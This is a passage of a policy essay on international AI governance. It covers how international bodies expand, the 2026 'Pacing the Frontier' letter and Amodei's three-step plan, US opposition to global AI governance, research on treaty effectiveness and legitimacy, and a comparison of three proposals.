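Crises are one cause, since governments may then accept what they refused before. The *Torrey Canyon* oil spill of 1967 led members of what is now the International Maritime Organization, which had dealt with safety at sea, to give it the task of setting pollution standards as well. After the euro debt crisis, governments used an existing clause in the EU treaties to put the European Central Bank in charge of supervising the largest banks. But crises can also destroy organisations. *What Kills International Organizations?* finds that outside shocks are a leading factor in their deaths, and by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures, 29% of those in existence died in the 1940s.

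International bodies also grow through interpretation of existing agreements, for example by the European Court or the nuclear agency's board. A new interpretation is harder for the public to notice than a new treaty, and nobody has to ratify it.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites organisational theorists who expect an international body's officials to look for new tasks when the old ones are finished, because their jobs depend on it. Governments often have a reason to agree, since adding a task to an existing organisation costs less than building a new one. But officials rarely make final decisions, so they mostly need governments to accept their proposals.

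International bodies can also gain power less visibly, through a change in what counts as consent. By 1972 the maritime organisation had so many members that its rules were taking too long to be ratified by the required two-thirds. It began to count a government as accepting a rule unless that government objected by a deadline. An AI body would probably want the same procedure, because technical limits on AI need frequent updating. The procedure is sensible for rules about the height of a ship's railing, but a country could become bound by a much lower limit on AI training because a small ministry missed a deadline.

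### What holds a body back

A narrow mandate has the best evidence as a safeguard against an international body growing into a government, but it would be hard to maintain for AI. A limit on training runs loses its effect as methods improve, so an AI agency would regularly need to change its own rules, and each change would be a chance to widen its mandate. The amendment procedure therefore matters. MIRI's earlier draft lets any member block an amendment, while its later agreement lets a small council change the text alone.

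Unanimity gives the members more protection. A clause dating from the Treaty of Rome lets the EU act where its treaties give it no specific power, but only to pursue the treaties' objectives and only if every government agrees. However, unanimity also makes court interpretations hard to overturn, as the rulings of the 1960s showed. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this problem by requiring unanimity to add a power but only a majority to remove one or overturn an interpretation.

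Expiry dates are rare, and only four of the 218 defunct organisations ended that way. One was the European Coal and Steel Community. Its treaty ran out in 2002 as planned, but its members transferred responsibility for coal and steel to the wider European Community instead of returning it to national governments. An expiry date works better if governments have to vote to renew the arrangement or transfer its powers. For AI, an expiry date also carries the risk that a limit could lapse just when the technology had become most dangerous.

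The right to leave protects a country as long as it can bear the consequences of leaving. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 at considerable cost, and the EU could not stop it. A body that sets test standards could easily survive a few departures. But a ban on superintelligence might fail if one leading developer left, so MIRI's agreement would require a departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Supporters of stricter AI limits will want tighter restrictions on leaving, which will give critics more reason to worry.

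### How far the record applies to AI

Most of this growth took years or decades. The nuclear agency took six years after the discovery in Iraq to adopt the additional protocol. Governments can move much faster when they are frightened. The Financial Action Task Force, Trager's model for an AI standards body, dealt only with money laundering until the attacks of 11 September 2001. By the end of October it had taken on terrorist financing and issued new standards for it. The task force is not among the 76 organisations in the dataset, so the slow averages may be a poor guide to informal bodies like it. After a serious AI disaster, governments might hand over emergency powers within days, before any parliament had debated them. A sensible precaution would be to have those powers lapse after a few months unless a fresh vote renews them.

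The political climate may affect an international body's growth as much as its design does. Much of the growth in the scores came in the two decades after the Cold War. Lenz (2017) warned that the rising authority of international organisations could provoke a backlash that stalls or reverses it. Faude and Karlsrud (2025), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times*, link the present strain on global governance to nationalism and shifts in power between states. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2023), in *International authority*, have extended their yearly scores to 2019, still too early to cover any organisation built for AI. Without a disaster, a modest AI body founded today seems more likely to stall than to take over its members' powers.

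The data are least useful for judging a joint AI laboratory. Delegation and pooling scores measure formal rules, but an AI project could come to dominate its members through the technology it had built, as Forethought fears, without any change to its charter. No organisation in these datasets has owned a technology that could disarm its members. Even the Danube Commission, which had police and courts, was made up of governments that had their own armies.

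## How has the public debate confused the two?

Most people learn about a proposal for governing AI from a headline, a speech or an open letter. They rarely see a text that sets out the powers it would create, and often no such text exists yet. So supporters and critics can describe the same proposal as a modest step or as a surrender of national government, and readers have little to check either description against. The most prominent case of 2026 began with a statement of about 150 words.

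### What the AI employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which is reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

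Washington could grant this request by funding research on verification and opening talks with other governments. It would not have to sign a treaty, admit inspectors or stop a training run. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers were not asking any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

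IFP, a Washington think tank, has since suggested that the United States use its AI talks with China to write guidelines for periods of rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on the same problems. This cooperation would be voluntary, but its purpose would be to make binding limits possible later.

Press coverage made the request sound stronger than it was. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described it as a call for an "international framework capable of throttling AI development", which would already have rules and someone to apply them. The signers wanted governments to develop the tools, but left open whether anyone should ever use them.

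### The charge of outsourcing sovereignty

Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* misreads the statement much more seriously, describing it as a proposal for an international body to "usurp the authority of the United States government". The statement mentions no such body. Its signers addressed the US government, which could refuse, and any later agreement would also need that government's consent.

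Much of the article concerns a different danger, that the United States would sign an accord with China and keep its word while Beijing broke its own. The article compares this to the Paris climate agreement, under which Washington pledged early cuts while China's emissions could rise until about 2030. Such an accord would be a bad bargain between two sovereign states, but either could withdraw, as the United States has twice done from the Paris agreement. The article also assumes that nobody could verify a deal inside China. Verification is a serious problem for small hidden clusters of chips, but inspectors could monitor large data centres if Beijing let them in.

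The article is more convincing on the question of who would staff the committee. It predicts that the signers would, because they know the subject and their opponents would not want to join. They could then decide how fast everyone else may progress, perhaps under rules that established companies can meet and new competitors cannot. The statement does not answer this concern. A device that measures training runs would work equally well for a national regulator, for two governments watching each other, or for a global agency with the power to shut the runs down, so governments could agree to build it without settling who would use it.

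The signers don't agree about this either. OpenAI, which endorsed the statement, wants the US government to lead the work. Dean Ball objected in 2025 that only a global organisation with unchecked power could enforce a ban on superintelligence. He now works at OpenAI and signed the statement, and he thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI signer, wants democratic processes to set the pace.

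*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, written by a supporter, predicts that an emergency would force the president to make quick decisions, with no time to build an expert bureaucracy, and that a deal with China would come out of that scramble. If this is right, whoever was president would control the tools, and Americans would have more reason to worry about concentrated power at home than about a committee abroad.

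### Amodei's three steps

About six weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signers, asked for more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI models, beginning now. He thought the idea had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By pacing he meant giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, without halting training. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

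1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team from an outside group, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess how the company trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and called on governments to require it of other companies. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
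2. **Democratic coordination.** AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying them seriously.

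None of the steps would create an international organisation. Governments could impose the first through national law. Limits agreed under the second would bind companies only where their own governments backed them. In the third, governments would negotiate with one another, and any of them could refuse. If those negotiations succeeded completely, they would probably produce binding limits with inspection.

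Most of the opposition was not about world government. President Trump rejected calls for AI safety rules three times in three days (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He argued that Washington already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that China would benefit most from a slowdown (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware'*). David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, put the responsibility on the companies. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said, adding that China would race ahead during any pause (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

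Chinese state media attacked the motive behind Amodei's call for an AI slowdown. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes an editorial in the state-backed Global Times, which accused him of trying to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of the global governance of AI. The accusation had some basis. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that Amodei's essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and called for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. But the Global Times complained that China would have too small a part in global governance, which is nearly the reverse of fearing world government.

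Other critics distrusted the person making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, asked who would choose the embedded evaluators, and whether a body controlled by industry should make decisions that affect all of humanity. The July statement raised the same doubts about who would control the tools, and Amodei's plan only partly resolves them. Evaluators with an employee's access could expose a company that broke its promises, but the companies would still write the common standards unless governments stepped in.

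One way to test whether an objection is about world government is to ask whether it would still apply if the United States slowed its own companies by national law. Trump's and Sacks's objections would still apply, since China would gain ground either way. So would the worry about companies setting their own rules. Washington already restricts chip sales without any international agreement.

Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) is an exception, because its objection does concern sovereignty. It warns that a "multinational AI regime" could import foreign restrictions on what AI systems may say, a worry that would disappear if the United States acted alone. It asks that any agreement preserve the First Amendment's protection of free speech. This worry can be answered fairly well. A treaty on the speed of AI development need not cover what models say,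 and the US Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

### The American position at the United Nations

The US government had been using the language of world government for a year before Amodei's essay. At a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) repeated this position as the president's policy, called efforts to control AI through the UN counterproductive, and said AI governance "must respect national sovereignty".

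The UN's new scientific panel and discussion forum cannot give governments orders. In NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, denied that they were "top-down power grabs" and said that regulation would stay with states. Commentators still took Kratsios's speech as a defence against a power grab. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised him for making clear that the UN would not "dictate" American policy.

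Kratsios was responding to real demands, though. According to the UN transcript of the debate, Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone's called for a ban on some uses of AI against civilians. China wanted the UN to play a central role. These governments wanted states to write rules together, some of them possibly binding, but none of the three asked for a body that would license or run AI development.

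Several speakers also used sovereignty as an argument for international rules. Algeria's foreign minister hoped that a UN convention on cybercrime could help states keep control of their own data. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework because a few countries and private companies held so much power over everyone else. Decisions made in California may limit the choices of a country with no leading AI company far more than a UN panel does.

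American officials have since used broader wording. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether, according to AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 22 September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day, Secretary-General Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information on new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. In November, at a summit of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

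Taken literally, these statements would rule out much of the international cooperation that the United States accepts. If postal and passport procedures count as global governance, so does the network of AI testing institutes, to which the United States still belongs. Daily Sabah also reports that Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. In practice, the United States cooperates on testing and negotiates directly with its main rival, but resists giving the UN a larger role. Claiming that it rejects all cooperation on AI would be the same mistake as calling the scientific panel a world government.

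Officials have also stretched the word "sovereignty". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, offered other countries "innovation sovereignty" in June 2026. Helberg measured a country's sovereignty by its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, and advised against trying to control every layer of the technology at home. That describes technological strength, which a country can lack and still be sovereign, or keep after giving up its final say over AI by treaty.

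Some opponents see control even in bodies that only advise or fund. The Substack writer kolaking calls a UN-backed fund for AI, a training network and the scientific panel "command-and-control reflexes" and places them in the tradition of five-year plans. The argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no committee can collect it. This is a strong objection to an agency that would decide who gets chips or which research may proceed, but a weak one to a panel whose reports anyone may ignore. Kolaking also cites an independent review that found the World Health Organization (WHO) structurally unable to cope with Covid-19, but that finding is poor evidence that such bodies have too much power.

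### A clause that ruled out lockdown orders

The WHO faced a similar dispute over the pandemic agreement its members began negotiating after Covid-19. In March 2023 Elon Musk wrote that countries should not cede authority to the WHO, and its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that they were not doing so. In May 2024, 24 Republican governors told President Biden that the agreement and related amendments threatened national sovereignty.

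The negotiators answered in the text of the agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. It gives the WHO's secretariat, including the director-general, no "authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" any country's laws or policies. It lists travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns as examples of measures the secretariat cannot impose. In committee, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States, which Trump had ordered out of the WHO, did not take part.

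The argument continued despite the clause. Two months later the US health department rejected separate amendments to the WHO's health regulations because, in its view, they would let the WHO order global lockdowns. The director-general's recommendations under those regulations are not binding.

The clause rules out delegating power to the WHO's staff, but it does not cancel the duties that states accept by joining. A government can reasonably object to those duties, such as the ones on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and the resulting vaccines. Drafters of an AI agreement could copy the clause only if it were true of their agreement. MIRI's earlier draft treaty could not include it, because the treaty's agency would be able to order a developer to pause a training run.

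### Strong limits that sound mild

Supporters of AI limits sometimes make the opposite mistake and describe a sweeping measure in the language of coordination. The word "pace" makes this easy. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Another signer from OpenAI, who had endorsed the same sentence, promised to fight against pausing forever.

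Nate Soares of MIRI called "pace" a "weasel-word" and complained that the "emerging risks" in the statement could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, agrees that this phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defends the choice, arguing that a plainer word such as "stop" would have lost many signatures. The ambiguity did help gather signatures, but it also makes their number weak evidence of support for any particular limit. It also helps critics like Dossier's, who can find a signer willing to consider a ban and present that as the hidden purpose of the whole statement.

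Amodei's "democratic coordination" has a similar problem. The heading suggests meetings and shared documents, but the step includes limits on how fast companies may improve their models. Once governments put such limits into law, a company that exceeded them would face penalties. Scher and colleagues at MIRI were more open about what they wanted. They put the aim of preventing superintelligence in their title and acknowledged the drawbacks of their agreement, including the loss of the American lead. Even readers who reject the agreement can tell that it would involve more than meetings.

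Labels can also make a proposal sound stronger than it is. In September 2026 allAfrica carried an opinion article that called for a "GLOBAL COP" but immediately added that this should not be an organisation that controls AI. The article proposed an international authority that would set minimum safety standards for the most advanced models, require independent testing and investigate major failures. None of these powers would let the authority arrest anyone or shut down a data centre, so "cop" overstates its power. The disclaimer may understate it, because the authority would have real control if it could order a company to submit to tests against the wishes of the company's government. If it could only press governments to order the tests, it would be closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the article names as a model.

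Kerry and colleagues, who oppose a single central body, described calls for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency as calls for "an international traffic cop". That agency cannot stop a violation itself, so the comparison makes the proposed body sound more powerful than the agency it would be modeled on.

### Whether the wording changes public support

In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about world government. Respondents read randomly assigned descriptions of such a government and said whether they would support it. Support was higher for a government described as democratic and limited to global issues. Americans were less favourable than people in most other countries.

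These respondents were reacting to differences in power as well as wording, since a government confined to global issues would do much less than one without that limit. The experiment therefore suggests that many people care about the scope of an international body when told what it is. To measure the effect of the label alone, researchers would have to describe an AI agency with the same powers to everyone and change only whether they called it "coordination" or "global government".

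## What should each kind of proposal be judged on?

Critics and supporters of AI proposals should pay as much attention to scope as Ghassim and Pauli's respondents did, because a decisive objection to a global laboratory may hardly matter for a test protocol.

The objection that some countries will cheat matters more for a cap on training runs than for a shared test. A country that secretly breaks the cap can gain a lead over everyone who obeys it, while one that quietly skips the test leaves the others about where they were before it joined. The objection that a dictator might take over the body matters more for a proposal to create the world's only advanced laboratory, because whoever captured it might dominate everyone else. Capturing a test protocol would bring little advantage. The objection that a scheme will change nothing is strongest against voluntary schemes.

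Comparing the proposals fairly therefore means judging each one on whether it would work, whether governments would accept it, whether any body it creates would have a right to make rules, and how much harm would follow if its designers were wrong.

### Effect

Calls for a treaty usually assume that treaties work. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tested this by reviewing quantitative research on treaties with more than two members. They found 224 studies among about 24,000 records. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with one of the researchers, 82 of the studies reported enough detail for a combined analysis, which covered 53 treaties. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises,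 the sea and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction.

Some treaties may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

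Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties also did better when few countries negotiated them, perhaps because large forums dilute a text until everyone can accept it. Effects were larger around the time of signing than after a treaty became law, so Poirier and Hoffman think negotiations may change behaviour more than legal duties do. This is somewhat encouraging for forums like the UN's Global Dialogue, where countries can only hold discussions.

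The studies measured very different outcomes, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was, so a very large study of a trivial improvement can score as high as a small study of a major one. A treaty may also show no effect because too few people have studied it well.

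The review also covers some AI proposals much better than others. It leaves out agreements between two countries, such as START I, the nearest precedent for an AI deal between the United States and China. It also leaves out the Financial Action Task Force, which Trager uses as a model and which was not created by a treaty. Its findings count most heavily against a UN convention on AI with 150 signatories, annual reports and no penalties.

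Even for nuclear weapons, the best-studied case, researchers disagree about how much a treaty has achieved. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with varying results. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that more than 190 countries have signed, that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This record doesn't show how much the treaty itself prevented, because countries with no plans for a bomb find it easiest to join and would have stayed non-nuclear anyway.

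The same difficulty affects Chayes and Chayes's finding that states mostly keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare relying on it to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

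Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's "depth", or how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Many arms treaties were shallow. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, and its members cheated. An Italian and a Japanese cruiser were each 20% larger than announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

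Their model shows why deeper agreements need stronger punishment. Two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% if they had no treaty. They agree to cut them, and if either cheats, both return to high tariffs for long enough to wipe out the cheat's gain. Two rounds of high tariffs are enough to enforce a cut of 5%. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation forever can enforce a cut of only about 37%.

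A deep limit on AI would be even harder to enforce this way. Other countries can still punish a country next year for cheating on tariffs, but they might be unable to punish one that had secretly built superintelligence. The threat of punishment has to work before the project finishes, so they would need to detect cheating early.

For voluntary schemes, depth matters more than compliance. The Paris Call's promise of outside testing is so loose that its signatories will probably keep it, so a better measure is whether any of them delayed a release or repaired a model because of a test. A global laboratory would be the deepest possible AI agreement, but no study can estimate its effect because no such body has existed.

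### Feasibility

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that governments will almost never make meaningful agreements about powerful AI before it causes trouble. The United States can regulate its own companies at home and wants little from other countries on AI. An agreement would also require both the United States and China to show outsiders details of models that they increasingly guard as strategic assets. Other countries have little leverage, and their proposals can look like attempts to catch up.

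Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. When the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, India and others did not fight for a better tier. Leicht takes this as proof that their diplomats had not understood the stakes. Opinions can also change during negotiations. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets and nearly failed once national leaders began to see AI as an economic question.

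Leicht expects agreements to come in a rush after a shock. The Washington Naval Treaty came four years after the First World War, when Britain could no longer afford to build ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran dealt with one danger from one country. Leicht wants researchers to prepare short, separable texts that exhausted leaders could adopt quickly.

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, also thinks that lasting rules may come only after a crisis. It cites Leicht and shares much of the argument, so its agreement adds less than a separate study would. The wider climate for international agreements is also poor. The United States and Russia have more than fifty years of practice at nuclear arms agreements, but they let the last treaty limiting their arsenals expire on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*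 (2026).

Three days after Amodei called for slower development, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), which sets out the conditions still to be met. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as "paced" development, which could mean a limit on what models can do or on how much computing power goes into building new ones. Someone, perhaps the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, would then have to check that companies complied. Finally, the US government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation between companies, bind companies that refused to join, and extend the arrangement to other countries.

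Trump has shown no interest in that, and Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time. Singer adds that the science of verification is young and that Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". But Singer thinks China's position may change when its own companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

Leicht's earlier pessimism has therefore held up for governments, but less well for companies. Chatham House expected companies to resist costly limits for commercial reasons, yet the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have now asked for some. That removes one obstacle to a national law, but it doesn't give Washington or Beijing a reason to trust the other.

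None of this counts against the testing network, which already works without China. It counts heavily against a treaty that would open American and Chinese data centres to inspection this year, but less against drafting one now for use after a shock. MIRI's agreement could be divided along the lines Leicht recommends, since two governments could declare and count their chips without restricting anyone's research. A global laboratory has the worst prospects, because leaders with only a few days to act in a crisis would have no time to build one. Choosing whatever is easiest to sign also has a drawback, since by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues such agreements are often easy because they require little.

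### Legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule, that is, to make rules and attach penalties to breaking them or benefits to keeping them. People have a reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules even when they think a particular rule is mistaken, and critics should try to reform the institution before trying to abolish it.

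By this definition, the testing network does not rule, because a country loses nothing by ignoring its guide. Trager's standards body does rule, because countries without a certificate would lose trade in AI technology. Its supporters cannot defend its right to do this by pointing out that membership is voluntary.

Buchanan and Keohane reject two common tests. The first treats a body as legitimate if states consented to it. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so it is hard to see how their consent could give a body the right to rule those citizens. Consent can also be less than fully voluntary, since a country must join the WTO to take a full part in the world economy. The second test demands as much democracy of a global body as of a state, which they consider unrealistic. Their own standard falls between the two. A body should do more than leave everyone better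 off than they would be without it, but it need not be perfectly just. Outsiders must also be able to question its goals and get them revised. Keohane later adapted the standard for places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, a description that largely fits the world as a whole.

The proposals for binding limits differ greatly on whether outsiders could question decisions made under them. Plan A's public logs would let scientists anywhere challenge the regulators. MIRI's agreement would leave the information, and the power to rewrite the text, with the American and Chinese governments. Democracies might sign it anyway out of fear, in which case their signatures would be weak evidence that the two powers had a right to rule them.

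MAGIC would do worst because it is deliberately secret, so outsiders could not check whether its researchers were right to call a system safe. Buchanan and Keohane ask for a weaker kind of authority from global bodies than from states, partly because global bodies generally do not wield coercive power. A body that ran the world's only advanced AI might have a great deal of coercive power. People could then reasonably demand what they demand of a government, including courts that can overrule its leaders and a way to remove those leaders.

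Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery and briefed with the help of experts, could supply some of the missing public consent. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, treat the AI race as a "stag hunt", another name for the assurance game. They therefore see the remedy as assurance rather than a single world power, and assurance requires verification and a witness every side believes. They think evaluators hired by the companies, using thresholds the companies wrote, cannot reassure a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

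An assembly might well be a credible judge of what people want, but it is less suited to judging whether a data centre in Inner Mongolia is secretly training a model. Its members would have to trust technical inspectors, so it would still matter who appoints those inspectors. It would also be hard to guarantee the independence of members who have to return home to an authoritarian government.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, describes the process in more detail:

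1. AI chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months.
2. People debate the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can amend or replace the draft.

Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for ignoring. Here, these could include exclusion from joint safety research and from preferential supplies of chips, so the document would create some of the same pressure as Trager's certificates. Landemore concedes that the chatbots' users may not represent humanity and that AI models often hold more extreme values than ordinary people do. The companies the document is meant to guide would also control the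 models that write its first draft.

One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further and would let a citizens' assembly set binding goals and constraints for AI. The assembly would then rule, but its members, chosen by lottery, could not be voted out. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book, argues that such plans would rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it".

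A more modest role would suit the crises that Leicht expects. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency to limit what officials may do in it, and could review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. That would help with emergency powers over AI, which are used when no parliament has time for a debate.

### The cost of being wrong

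A weak rule can do harm by making people feel safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country is secretly running a forbidden project, and that inspectors never accuse an innocent country. If inspections would catch nine secret projects out of ten, a clean report lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would catch only one in ten, a clean report lowers it only to about 9%. The two reports may look the same, but a government that relaxes its own intelligence work after the second makes itself less safe.

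The main risk of the testing network is false assurance. Its agent exercise had lenient AI judges and faulty test environments, so a regulator who treated a good score as proof of safety could approve a dangerous model. But the institutes can repeat the test the next month and correct the mistake without dismantling anything.

Stronger bodies bring a risk of capture, where the people a body is supposed to control come to control it. An agency with real power over companies would need staff who understand the work, and most of those people work for the companies. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, less than the large private laboratories spend in a week. Strict limits would also give governments access to code and researchers, which they could abuse.

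A treaty's errors are partly reversible. Members can leave it or narrow it, though they cannot take back secrets that inspectors have learned or undo the lead that a cheating member has gained. Caplan's argument about totalitarianism is a reason to think a global authority's errors might be permanent if it controlled a technology that nobody outside could match. An unregulated race is also dangerous, so each proposal should be compared with what would probably happen without it. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone within a few years will rightly fear a weak rule more than an oppressive one. The risk of abuse matters more if that danger seems smaller or more distant.

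### Three proposals compared

The table applies the four criteria to one proposal of each kind: the existing testing network, MIRI's agreement of November 2025, and MAGIC.

| | Testing network (voluntary) | MIRI's agreement (binding limits) | MAGIC (global authority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Better test methods; no reported case of a government stopping a model because of a joint result | Could stop large training runs, but needs ever wider policing as methods improve | Unknown; nothing like it has existed |
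| Feasibility | Already running, without China | Neither the United States nor China wants it now | Companies are far ahead of its planned starting point and would have to stop |
| Legitimacy | Claims no power over states, though a few institutes run the tests | Two governments could veto other countries' training runs and rewrite the rules | Many countries would obey the ban and few would take part in the research |
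| Cost of error | A false "safe" result, which a new test can correct | A hidden project, stolen secrets, surveillance of researchers or a war over a false alarm | Capture of the only advanced AI, perhaps for good |
| Verdict | Continue, but do not treat a good score as proof of safety | Develop the inspection methods now, and keep the research restrictions in reserve | Do not adopt |
| Evidence for a better verdict | A government delays or changes a model because of a joint test | An American and Chinese trial inspection that protects both sides' secrets | A tested way for members to shut the laboratory down from outside |
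| Evidence for a worse verdict | Regulators drop their own checks because a model passed a joint test | Someone trains a dangerous model on a small cluster | An international AI project conceals a serious accident from its members |

The verdict on MIRI's agreement is the least certain because it depends on whether superintelligence is close and whether it would be lethal, which neither institutional history nor treaty research can settle. Strong evidence that both are true would justify the research restrictions despite their drawbacks. It might also strengthen the case for MAGIC, but only if several separate projects looked more dangerous than one and the members could still stop that one.

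### Borrowed guilt and borrowed innocence

Two faulty arguments become easy to spot once a proposal's powers are clear. The first, which could be called borrowed guilt, rejects a weak proposal for the faults of a strong one. A critic might reason as follows:

1. A global AI authority could become a tyranny.
2. A common format for reporting AI incidents is also a form of global AI governance.
3. Governments should therefore reject the common format.

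The first statement is plausible, and the second is true if "global governance" has its usual broad meaning. But the danger in the first comes from controlling AI, which a reporting format doesn't do. The critic must also show that the format would probably grow into the authority. The history of international organisations gives this little support, since worldwide bodies with a single task have rarely taken on many more. Better objections to a reporting format include the risk that it would leak trade secrets or help attackers.

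Borrowed innocence is the mistake of defending a strong proposal by pointing to a harmless weak one. For example, a supporter might argue that governments have cooperated on aviation for about eighty years without creating a tyranny, so nobody needs to worry about an international AI laboratory such as MAGIC. Aviation standards are mostly harmless because each state can notify ICAO that it will do things differently, and because states and airlines keep their own aircraft. MAGIC's members would give up the right to develop advanced AI themselves, so a supporter would have to show what else would restrain the laboratory.

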